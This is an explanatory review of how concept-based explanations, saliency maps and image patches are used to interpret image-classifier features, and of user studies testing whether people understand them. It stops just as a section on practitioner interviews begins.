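# Human-named concepts as explanations of neural network features, and how to check them against expected features

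## Saliency maps, image patches and named concepts

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "ambulance" or "van". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process the photograph through many layers of simple numerical operations. Training on many labelled photographs adjusts the settings of these operations until the labels come out right, without anyone writing rules for what an ambulance looks like. Training does not specify which parts of the photographs the network should use, so two equally accurate networks can rely on quite different ones.

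Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, frame the problem as a question an auditor might ask. When a network classifies ambulances, does it rely on the red cross and the flashing lights, or on the blue sky behind them? If nearly every ambulance in the training photographs stood under a clear sky and nearly every van stood in a narrow street, the sky would predict the label about as well as the cross, and the accuracy figures would not reveal which one the network used. To answer the auditor, someone has to translate the network's internal numbers into words like "blue sky".

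### Features, units and concepts

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new set, its activations, and the last layer produces one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A feature is a pattern in the input that a network has learned to respond to or rely on. A network can respond to a pattern without relying on it. For example, some activations may rise whenever there is sky in the picture without affecting the ambulance score. The auditor wants to know which patterns the network relies on.

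The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, dates modern work on this to 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the filters of an early deep image classifier had learned. Early layers detected edges, and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. This encouraged the hope that each neuron would stand for one nameable thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have since used the word "feature" for other things too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space (weighted mixtures of many neurons) and components of circuits, small subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour.

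*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) clears up some of the confusion by distinguishing the vehicle, the thing inside the network that does the representing, from the content, the property it represents. Below, "feature" means the content and "unit" means the vehicle. A unit can be a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at every position in the image), or a direction in the activations that researchers treat as representing one feature.

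A concept is a property people can name, such as an object, a part, a colour or a combination of these ("red cross on a white door"). A concept-based explanation describes a model's behaviour in terms of concepts instead of pixels. A feature may not match any concept, because a network may learn a pattern that people have no name for.

### Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

A saliency map is a heat map marking the pixels that most influenced one prediction. The basic version comes from calculus. Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that the network gives to class $c$ on image $x$. The map is the derivative of that score with respect to the image:

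$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

For each pixel, this number is how fast the ambulance score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. Plotting large values as bright and small ones as dark shows which pixels the score is most sensitive to.

These raw maps tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over regions that mean nothing to a human viewer. The network may actually use those pixels, but there are reasons to distrust the gradient as a measure of importance. One is saturation. Once the flashing lights have pushed the ambulance score close to its ceiling, a small change in them barely moves the score, so an important feature gets a small gradient. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the speckle arises because the gradient fluctuates sharply between nearly identical images. They changed one photograph in small steps towards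 a faintly noisy copy that looked identical to the eye. The network classified the image correctly at every step, but the derivatives at a single pixel varied widely.

Their remedy is to average. Make $n$ copies of the photograph, add random noise to the pixels of each copy, compute a map for every copy and take the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

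Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging keeps the sensitivity that all the copies share and tends to cancel speckle that differs between them. The experiments used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range, and using more than 50 copies changed them little.

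Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare the maps with, so they inspected 200 images by eye and found the smoothed maps more coherent than the raw ones. A map that closely matches the object may look better to a viewer without reflecting the network's computation any more accurately. The averaging also adds some noise of its own, because it pushes some pixel values outside the range an image can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts that share at up to 12.62%.

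How a saliency map is displayed also matters. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which gives sharper pictures. But if black is coded as zero, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, however much the classifier depends on it.

Suppose the auditor gets a clean map for one ambulance photograph, bright over the door with the red cross and dark over the sky. The map is evidence that the network doesn't rely on the sky in this photograph. It does not settle what the network uses on the door, because the bright region contains the colour red, a cross shape, sharp edges between red and white, and a stretch of white bodywork, all in the same place. According to the abstract of *CRAFT*, a later method for extracting concepts, heat maps reveal "where" a model looks but not "what" it finds there. *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi, De Santis and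 colleagues, 2024) starts from much the same complaint.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what named concepts can add to a heat map. A network trained on ImageNet labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The researchers showed the ordinary heat map alongside the two most influential concepts their method had found, which they named "dirt" and "ski pants". These names make sense of the mistake, because photographs of shovels often contain dirt, and often contain people in ski pants clearing snow from a driveway. Few people would have guessed skiwear from a bright patch over the astronaut's legs.

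A saliency map is also a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction, while the auditor asked about ambulances in general. That question calls for a global explanation, which covers a model's behaviour over many inputs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, point out that it is awkward to build a global explanation from local ones. For example, if the ears are brighter in the map for one cat photograph than in the map for another, someone has to go through the maps one at a time and judge how important ears are for "cat", and people tend to see in the maps what they already believe. Kim and colleagues also cite work in which some saliency methods gave similar maps for a trained network and for one with random settings.

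### TCAV: testing a concept that someone supplies

Kim and colleagues proposed starting from the concept instead. The auditor could use their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), on the blue sky as follows.

The researcher first collects a set of pictures that show the concept and a second set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues report results with as few as 30 concept pictures, gathered with a search engine. The researcher then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. If that layer has $m$ neurons, each picture's activations form a point in an $m$-dimensional space.

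The next step is to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points. It finds a flat boundary with the sky pictures on one side and the random pictures on the other. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the sky side. Moving a picture's activations at this layer along $v$ makes them more like those of a sky picture.

Then take a photograph $x$ of an ambulance, with activations $f(x)$, and ask whether a tiny step along $v$ would raise the ambulance score. With $h$ for the part of the network that turns these activations into the ambulance score, the answer is a directional derivative:

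$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

A positive value means that a bit more "sky" raises the network's score for "ambulance". As in a saliency map, the value is a derivative, but it is taken along a concept instead of a single pixel.

Finally, TCAV computes $S(x)$ for every available ambulance photograph. The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If $S(x)$ is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8. The score is one number for a whole class, so TCAV gives a global explanation.

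Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. To guard against that, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used networks, the concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras, as most people would have guessed.

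The TCAV score counts only the sign of a concept's effect, so a concept that raises the ambulance score very slightly in every photograph still gets a perfect 1.0. It also relies on each concept pushing the output in a fairly steady direction. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the output depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. Every concept is then essential, but adding one can flip the output either way depending on the others, so TCAV may miss them all.

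The vector can also represent more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. A "blue sky" vector could similarly be partly a vector for blue, or for outdoor light.

The main limitation for the auditor is that TCAV tests only concepts that someone has thought of and illustrated. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a model relies on the sky won't collect pictures of it to test. Yeh and colleagues note that even ten concepts with high scores may be far from sufficient to account for the predictions, and that concepts supplied by people may reflect confirmation bias.

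Combinations of concepts are even harder to test. Balayn and colleagues observe that testing "cross sign without sky" requires a set of pictures showing exactly that, which may not exist. Preparing examples also still takes work, and Bianchi, Campi and colleagues name hand-made concept sets as a limit on these methods in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*.

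### ACE: finding patches automatically

If nobody knows which concepts to test, a program can propose some. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a method that proposes concepts using image patches, which are pieces cropped from images and shown as examples of what a network responds to.

ACE starts with photographs of one class, and 50 were enough in the paper's experiments. It cuts each photograph up three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to get both large pieces (a whole wheel, a face) and small ones (a bit of texture). It then enlarges every piece to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records the activations at one layer. Finally, it clusters pieces with similar activations.

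ACE drops pieces that fit their cluster badly, along with clusters that come from only one or a few photographs. This removes a patch of grass beside a single police van but keeps the asphalt that appears under nearly every van. Finally, ACE uses each remaining cluster in place of the example pictures in TCAV and computes its TCAV score. *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a faster way to compute concept vectors, still uses TCAV and ACE as test cases.

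Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in an Inception v3 network, and some results resemble the ambulance question. For "police van", the lettering on the vehicle mattered but the asphalt did not. For "basketball", the cluster showing players' jerseys was the most important, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 training photographs from that class and found a jersey in 48.

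They also checked whether the clusters affect the network's predictions. When they removed the five top-scoring concepts from photographs the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of them. In another test, they pasted patches from a class's four top clusters at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still gave the right label more than 80% of the time, so the arrangement of the patches had little effect on its predictions for those classes.

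ACE can find a feature that nobody specified in advance, which TCAV cannot, but it returns only clusters of image crops. For example, a cluster might contain crops from the side of an ambulance, each showing a red cross on white paint. The crops share a colour, a shape, a contrast and a material, and the cluster doesn't show which of these caused them to be grouped together. The labels in the published examples ("lava", "jersey") are the researchers' own interpretations.

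When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe clusters in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". That is decent agreement for free-form naming, but a network that relies on faces differs from one that relies on people. Similarity inside the network can also differ from similarity as people see it. ACE put wavy, calm and shiny ocean in three separate clusters with similar scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network treats them as different things.

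### Human computation and the ESP game

Whoever reads a saliency map or image patch has to name what it shows. Another option is to give the naming to many people as a separate task. This is a form of human computation, which means organising many people, through paid crowd work or games, to do small tasks that machines do poorly. *Human Computation*, a 2011 survey by Quinn and Bederson, traces the modern use of the term to Luis von Ahn's 2005 thesis, which defines it as "utilizing human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve".

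They distinguish human computation from crowdsourcing, in which an open crowd does work that employees used to do. The two overlap, but in human computation a system sets the task and people carry out a step of its procedure. Some people take part for money, and others because the task is fun. Around 2010, about 90% of tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, paid ten cents or less.

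The standard example of the fun kind is the ESP game, which *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) described when software could not yet label ordinary web images reliably. The server pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same picture. They cannot communicate, and each types words until both have typed the same one. They then move on to the next picture, trying to match on as many as possible in two and a half minutes.

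Players are told to think like each other and are never asked to describe the picture. Since the picture is the only thing the partners share, the easiest way to match is to type something that is in it. The matching word becomes a label. When the picture comes up again with a new pair, that word is taboo, so they have to type something more specific than "man" or "car".

In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Von Ahn and Dabbish then showed 20 images, each with its first six labels, to 15 people who had not played the game. On average, these raters said they would use about five of the six labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and they judged about one label in sixty to be unrelated to the image.

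Agreement between strangers is thus a simple way to check a word, and the same idea applies to naming what a network has learned. However, it favours obvious words, which the taboo words only partly correct. The game also labels whole photographs. Players looking at an ambulance might well produce "ambulance", "sky", "road" and "cross", all correctly, but the auditor still wouldn't know which of these the network relies on. To find out, people have to name the regions or patches that an explanation method has picked out, as they do in SECA, the crowd-labelling system of Balayn and colleagues.

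Once the concepts have names, one can count them instead of relying on inspection. A typicality score measures how strongly each concept is associated with each predicted label. Balayn and colleagues take the term from cognitive psychology, where researchers ask people to rate how strongly a property goes with a concept.

### Comparing learned features with expected ones

Words also let people check whether a network uses the features they think it should. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) propose this check in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers on whether models keep working when their inputs change. They found little work in which people diagnose a model by looking at its features, and they outlined how people might do this.

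The first step is to describe the model's features in words. Tocchetti and colleagues argue that saliency maps and image patches are too open to interpretation to be compared with anything, and they call for concept-based explanations obtained through human computation. The expected features, which are the concepts that people or domain experts think a model should use for the task, must also be collected. Very few studies had attempted this, so Tocchetti and colleagues point to research on gathering commonsense knowledge from text collections, crowd tasks or games much like ESP. A practitioner would at first compare the two lists using interactive tools, and later software could perhaps do some of the reasoning. Feature alignment is the degree to which the features a model uses match the expected ones.

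They do this because a correct prediction may rest on a meaningless feature. Suppose the ambulance classifier relies on blue sky. It labels its test photographs correctly because they came from the same source as the training photographs and have the same skies. Blue sky is then a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The classifier will make errors when it is used at night or in a covered hospital bay.

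The usual defence against failure in new conditions is to collect or generate pictures of those conditions and test the model on them, which requires knowing the conditions in advance. Tocchetti and colleagues note that cost, privacy rules, contracts or change over time can make this impossible. Inspecting the model's features gives an indirect estimate of how it will perform on data nobody has yet.

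It is hard to test whether an explanation method would detect reliance on the sky in ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain which features they use. Researchers therefore sometimes create a planted bias, a spurious feature they deliberately add to the training data, so that they know the right explanation beforehand.

The proposal assumes that aligning a model better with human reasoning makes it more robust, an assumption the survey attributes to earlier work on such alignment. This is plausible for the sky but less clear for the basketball jerseys in the ACE experiment. Most people would probably say that a network should look for the ball in a basketball picture, so the jersey counts as a mismatch, even though jerseys are related to basketball. A network that relies on jerseys will probably handle pictures of new professional games but do badly on pictures of children playing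 in a driveway, so how much the mismatch matters depends on which pictures the network will get.

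## Experiments on what people understand from saliency maps and patches

An auditor still has to read a saliency map correctly. To test whether people do, researchers can build a network whose behavior they know, show people explanations of it and check what those people conclude. Kim and colleagues ran such an experiment in the paper that introduced TCAV.

### Maps of captioned photographs

One experiment used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom of each. In one training set, the caption always named the object. In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in some or all of the photographs. Four networks trained on these sets were then tested on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture, and if it fell, it had been using the caption. Every network relied mostly on the picture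 for cabs, but for cucumbers, whether a network used the picture or the caption varied with the share of wrong captions.

Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then judged two of the networks, one trained with only correct captions and one with only random ones. Each worker saw maps from one network, made with SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral starting image to the real one. For each set of four photographs and their maps, the worker rated how important the picture was to the network, how important the caption was, and how confident they felt.

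The workers identified the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong concept. They were highly confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. Whenever one kind of saliency map led them to the right answer, the other kind did not.

Saliency maps should work well for this task. The caption is at the bottom of the image and the object is elsewhere, so the workers only had to compare the brightness of two regions, without working out what the network had found in either.

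The experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV. The TCAV scores matched the networks' real behaviour, but the researchers read those scores themselves and didn't show them to the workers. The researchers had also given TCAV the two concepts to compare.

### Deciding whether to trust a model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants looked at photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model was sound. The others had a planted background bias, wrong labels in the training data, or a final layer reset to random values, or were tested on breeds missing from their training data.

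People rejected the model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2. They also rejected the reset model and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. They said they did so because the predictions were wrong, and rarely cited the maps as a reason.

A biased model can make correct predictions, so the model with the planted bias is the one that matters to the auditor. Its median rating was 2 with plain gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Two of the three kinds of map lowered people's opinion of the biased model, but ratings varied widely and some people still recommended it. Most participants said that the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but many of them didn't treat this mismatch between learned and expected features as a reason to reject the model.

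Adebayo and colleagues caution that using dog breeds may have made it easy for participants to rely on the predicted labels. People who know nothing about the subject might pay more attention to the maps.

The follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), dealt with users who don't know what to look for. It describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag printed on the image.

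Two hundred people did the dog-breed rating task, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only one of the two groups got an explicit warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
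|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People rejected the biased model only when they had been warned and saw TCAV scores. This is some evidence for named concepts over saliency maps, because people used both on the same models. But the difference is only one point on a five-point scale.

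Saliency maps may help a user who already suspects the right feature. The ratings don't support this, since the warning made no difference to the people with SmoothGrad maps, but Adebayo and colleagues found better evidence in measurements made without participants. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training data, and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. Their similarity measure is close to 0 for two unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, maps from a network that relied on it scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so a user who suspects the tag can pick an X-ray that has one and see it highlighted on the map. The maps did much worse with the blurred background.

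Someone who doesn't already suspect a tag will probably look at ordinary X-rays, which have no tag for a map to highlight. With three of the four methods, the biased network's maps of these X-rays looked different from a sound network's. But nothing in the maps indicated a tag, and an auditor usually has only one network and so can't make this comparison.

The maps also produced false alarms. On tagged X-rays, the maps of a sound network that ignored the tag still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for a network that relied on it. A tag that appears bright in a map is fairly weak evidence that the network uses it. Something similar may have misled the workers who judged the captions. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it distinguished the biased network from the sound one only when the tag was among the tested concepts.

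*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals, and it proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on how well they do this. But an auditor also needs the signal to be visible to a person, and the unwarned participants did not reliably act on it.

### Spotting wrong predictions

People also use explanations to judge whether a particular prediction is right. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested how well they can do this in 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. Two of the four methods they compared, GradCAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. GradCAM marks the regions that contributed to a prediction, and BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with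 patches from the training images. The main comparison used photographs of 200 bird species and left out the species names, so that workers couldn't rely on what they already knew.

In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With GradCAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With ProtoPNet's patches, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. Kim, Meister and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. But there was no group without explanations, so some of these workers may have been inclined to trust a computer anyway.

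In another task, workers saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With GradCAM, workers succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model had classified the photograph correctly, and 26.4% of the time when it had not. When asked which of the four predictions the model had chosen, workers were right for 69.2% of the correctly classified photographs and 53.6% of the others.

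These figures suggest that the maps did communicate something, since workers could often tell which class the model preferred even when it was wrong. They could not tell that it was wrong, but it is not obvious that a map should reveal this. If a model confuses two sparrow species while relying on the beak and wings, an accurate map would highlight those parts and look sensible.

ProtoTree and ProtoPNet explain a prediction by showing a training patch next to the part of the photograph they matched it with. Workers rated how similar the two looked, and for ProtoTree the correlation between their ratings and the model's similarity scores was only 0.06. The ratings for ProtoPNet also showed no significant relationship with the model's scores. A person who names what the two patches have in common may therefore name something that played no part in the match.

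Other researchers criticised the design of *HIVE* in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023). They object that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, and that *HIVE* grouped patches by class and hid their activation values, although many part-prototype classifiers don't work that way. Kim, Meister and colleagues also simplified some explanations. ProtoTree can take up to ten decisions to reach an answer, but workers made only the last two because the full version had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. That probably made ProtoTree look easier to use than it is.

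The workers were also not bird experts, and their sessions lasted about 7 to 14 minutes on average. Most experiments in this area share this weakness. They show what a newcomer gets from an explanation in a few minutes, but not whether, for example, a radiologist who has studied one network's maps for months has learned which bright spots to ignore.

The workers still valued the explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

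### Learning to predict a model's answers

The strongest evidence in favour of saliency maps comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, who recruited 1,150 people. Their idea is that someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Participants first studied a set of photographs with the model's answers and, in most groups, an explanation for each. They then predicted the model's answers on new photographs, this time without explanations. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ the prediction of a person who studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ the prediction of a person who studied the same examples without them, then

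$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall utility score combines the values from three sessions. People don't see the explanations during the test, so they can't do well just by reading the answer off the map or by liking it. One control group got maps of what stands out to the human eye, which contain no information about the model. This checks whether any heat map would help, for instance by making people look more carefully.

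One of the three tasks used a model that separates huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had studied GradCAM maps predicted the model's answers correctly 84.1% of the time, versus 62.9% for people without explanations. The uninformative maps did not help. So people can discover a spurious feature from its location alone.

This seems to conflict with the results of Adebayo and colleagues, but differences between the tasks may explain why. Snow and grass surround the animal, so a map that is bright everywhere except on the animal reveals the rule, while a small tag that is missing from most images offers no such clue. The participants also only had to predict an answer, whereas the quality testers had to decide whether a mismatch was bad enough to stop a sale.

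Maps helped less in the other two tasks. In one, the model classified leaves that only specialists can tell apart, and the best maps raised people's accuracy by roughly 13%. In the other, the model had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes and had misclassified half of the photographs, and no map helped. Colin, Fel and colleagues found that standard measures of how faithfully a map reflects the model did not predict whether it would help people. Scores for how complex a map is, and for how hard it is to tell from the map what drives the decision, predicted the failures better.

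Fel and colleagues used the same three tasks to test CRAFT, their method for extracting concepts. CRAFT cuts photographs into crops and records the network's activations for each crop as one row of a matrix $A$. It then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Users see each concept as the crops that contain the most of it. CRAFT can also draw a heat map for each concept in a given photograph. Some participants got only the crops, which show what the network responds to, and others also got the heat maps, which show where it is in the photograph.

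| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM maps | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE patches | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, crops alone were about as useful as GradCAM maps alone. The two together were clearly better, and people who had both predicted the model's output correctly 95.5% of the time in the last session. Location is therefore useful, especially when people can also see what the network detected there. The scores for the ordinary maps come from earlier published work by Colin, Fel and colleagues, so the groups being compared took part at different times.

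On the leaf task, CRAFT's lead over the best ordinary saliency maps is too small to mean much. The fox results are hard to reconcile with the idea that maps fail because they don't show what the network found, since patches should then have helped, and they didn't. People who studied ACE patches predicted the fox model's answers correctly less than half the time, which was worse than people who had no explanation.

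In a separate test in the CRAFT study, volunteers looked at five crops of the same class and picked out the one that belonged to a different concept. Machine learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and others 61%, against 20% by chance. The crops of a concept therefore have something in common that people can see, though a fair number of people miss it. This is evidence for showing people crops but not yet for naming concepts, because no participant had to put a concept into words.

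Colin, Fel and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with artificial images in which people tried to identify the features that biased a model. People given concept-based explanations did no better than people given no explanation.

### Predicting what activates a unit

The auditor may also want to know what a single unit inside the network responds to. Researchers usually explain a unit by showing the photographs that activate it most, or synthetic images that a program has adjusted until the unit responds very strongly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested both methods on units of Inception V1, an image classifier. Participants saw reference images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought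 would activate it more.

Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating image instead of nine, accuracy fell to 73% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. The experiments were small, with 10 people in the first and 23 in the second. In the second, people who had worked with such networks did no better than the others, so expertise may matter less than expected, at least for this task.

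These scores are an upper limit because one of the two new photographs activated the unit about as strongly as any photograph can, and the other about as weakly. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with more than 1,900 workers, nine networks and 767 units. Accuracy with real photographs was around 80% for every network, and it dropped sharply when the two new photographs were less extreme. Networks with more parameters or far more training data were no easier to understand than a model from almost a decade earlier.

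A person can also choose correctly in this task without being able to name the property the unit responds to. The reference images share several properties, and the person can match a new photograph to them by its general look.

People may be able to choose the correct photograph without looking at the images that strongly activate the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that they can work by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn, the unit is not a corn detector, and a person can reject the new photograph that contains corn. To measure this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the activation range, which reveal little or nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another.

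In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, the first network had scored 83% and the second 80%. These new baselines reverse the order, because the second network was about 27 points above its baseline and the first 23. Elimination makes small differences between networks meaningless, though it doesn't account for most of the accuracy.

### Pointing to features and describing them

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues therefore designed two tasks with no options to eliminate. In one, people click where they expect the feature to be in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

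The study covered six networks. Two were trained on photographs with class labels. The other four were foundation models, which are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text.

To avoid neurons that respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each network. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a mixture of a few directions chosen from several thousand. They hoped each direction, or feature, would stand for one thing. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they then selected the three features that contributed most to the prediction. This selection matters for the auditor because the earlier experiments mostly tested randomly chosen units, whether or not the network relied on them.

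For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image, the nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where it was active in those photographs. In the clicking task, the researchers compared each click with a heat map of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the map's average value. The score is

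$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click scores 0.5 on a pixel of average value and 1 on the brightest pixel. For example, if 70% of pixels lie at or below the average and the clicked pixel is brighter than 85% of the map, the score is 0.75. This scoring makes features that cover a small spot comparable with features that spread across the image.

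The researchers scored the descriptions on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how similar a description is to crops of the photographs that activate the feature, as measured by a version of CLIP. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19 on average, and the highest scores are around 0.35. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, 377 participants and about 13,400 responses remained.

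| Network | Learned from | Clicking score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
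| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size, on clicking, plausibility and agreement. A network's performance on tasks such as classification did not significantly predict how well people understood its features. People felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the lowest agreement. As in the caption experiment, people who misread an explanation were mostly unaware of it.

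The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features are. Networks whose features activate in small image regions scored higher on all three measures, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. A feature confined to a headlight is easier to locate and name than one spread over half the street. Networks that group things into broad categories as people do, such as separating animals from plants, also tended to score higher. But six networks are too few to separate the effects of these two properties from each other or from other differences in training.

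The size of the gap also depends on how the clicks are scored. When the researchers compared the same clicks with heat maps from a different method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from about 6 points to 1.4, and the smaller label-trained network fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The experiment may also have favoured the label-trained networks because it used only ImageNet photographs and selected features that mattered for ImageNet labels.

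The description task is the part of the study most relevant to explanations in words, and also the hardest to score. The plausibility score measures how well a description fits the pictures according to CLIP, and six alternative models gave broadly similar results. The score doesn't measure whether the description fits the network's feature. If a feature responds to the red of a cross and a participant writes "ambulance", the description fits the crops well but is wrong about what the network detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check this directly, because there is no reliable way to compare a sentence with an internal feature of the networks they studied.

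## Interviews and debugging sessions with practitioners

The participants in the experiments above judged networks they weren't responsible for, and many had never built one. Someone deciding whether a classifier is ready for release can also examine the training data, retrain the network or consult an expert, and an explanation is useful to them if it leads to a repair.

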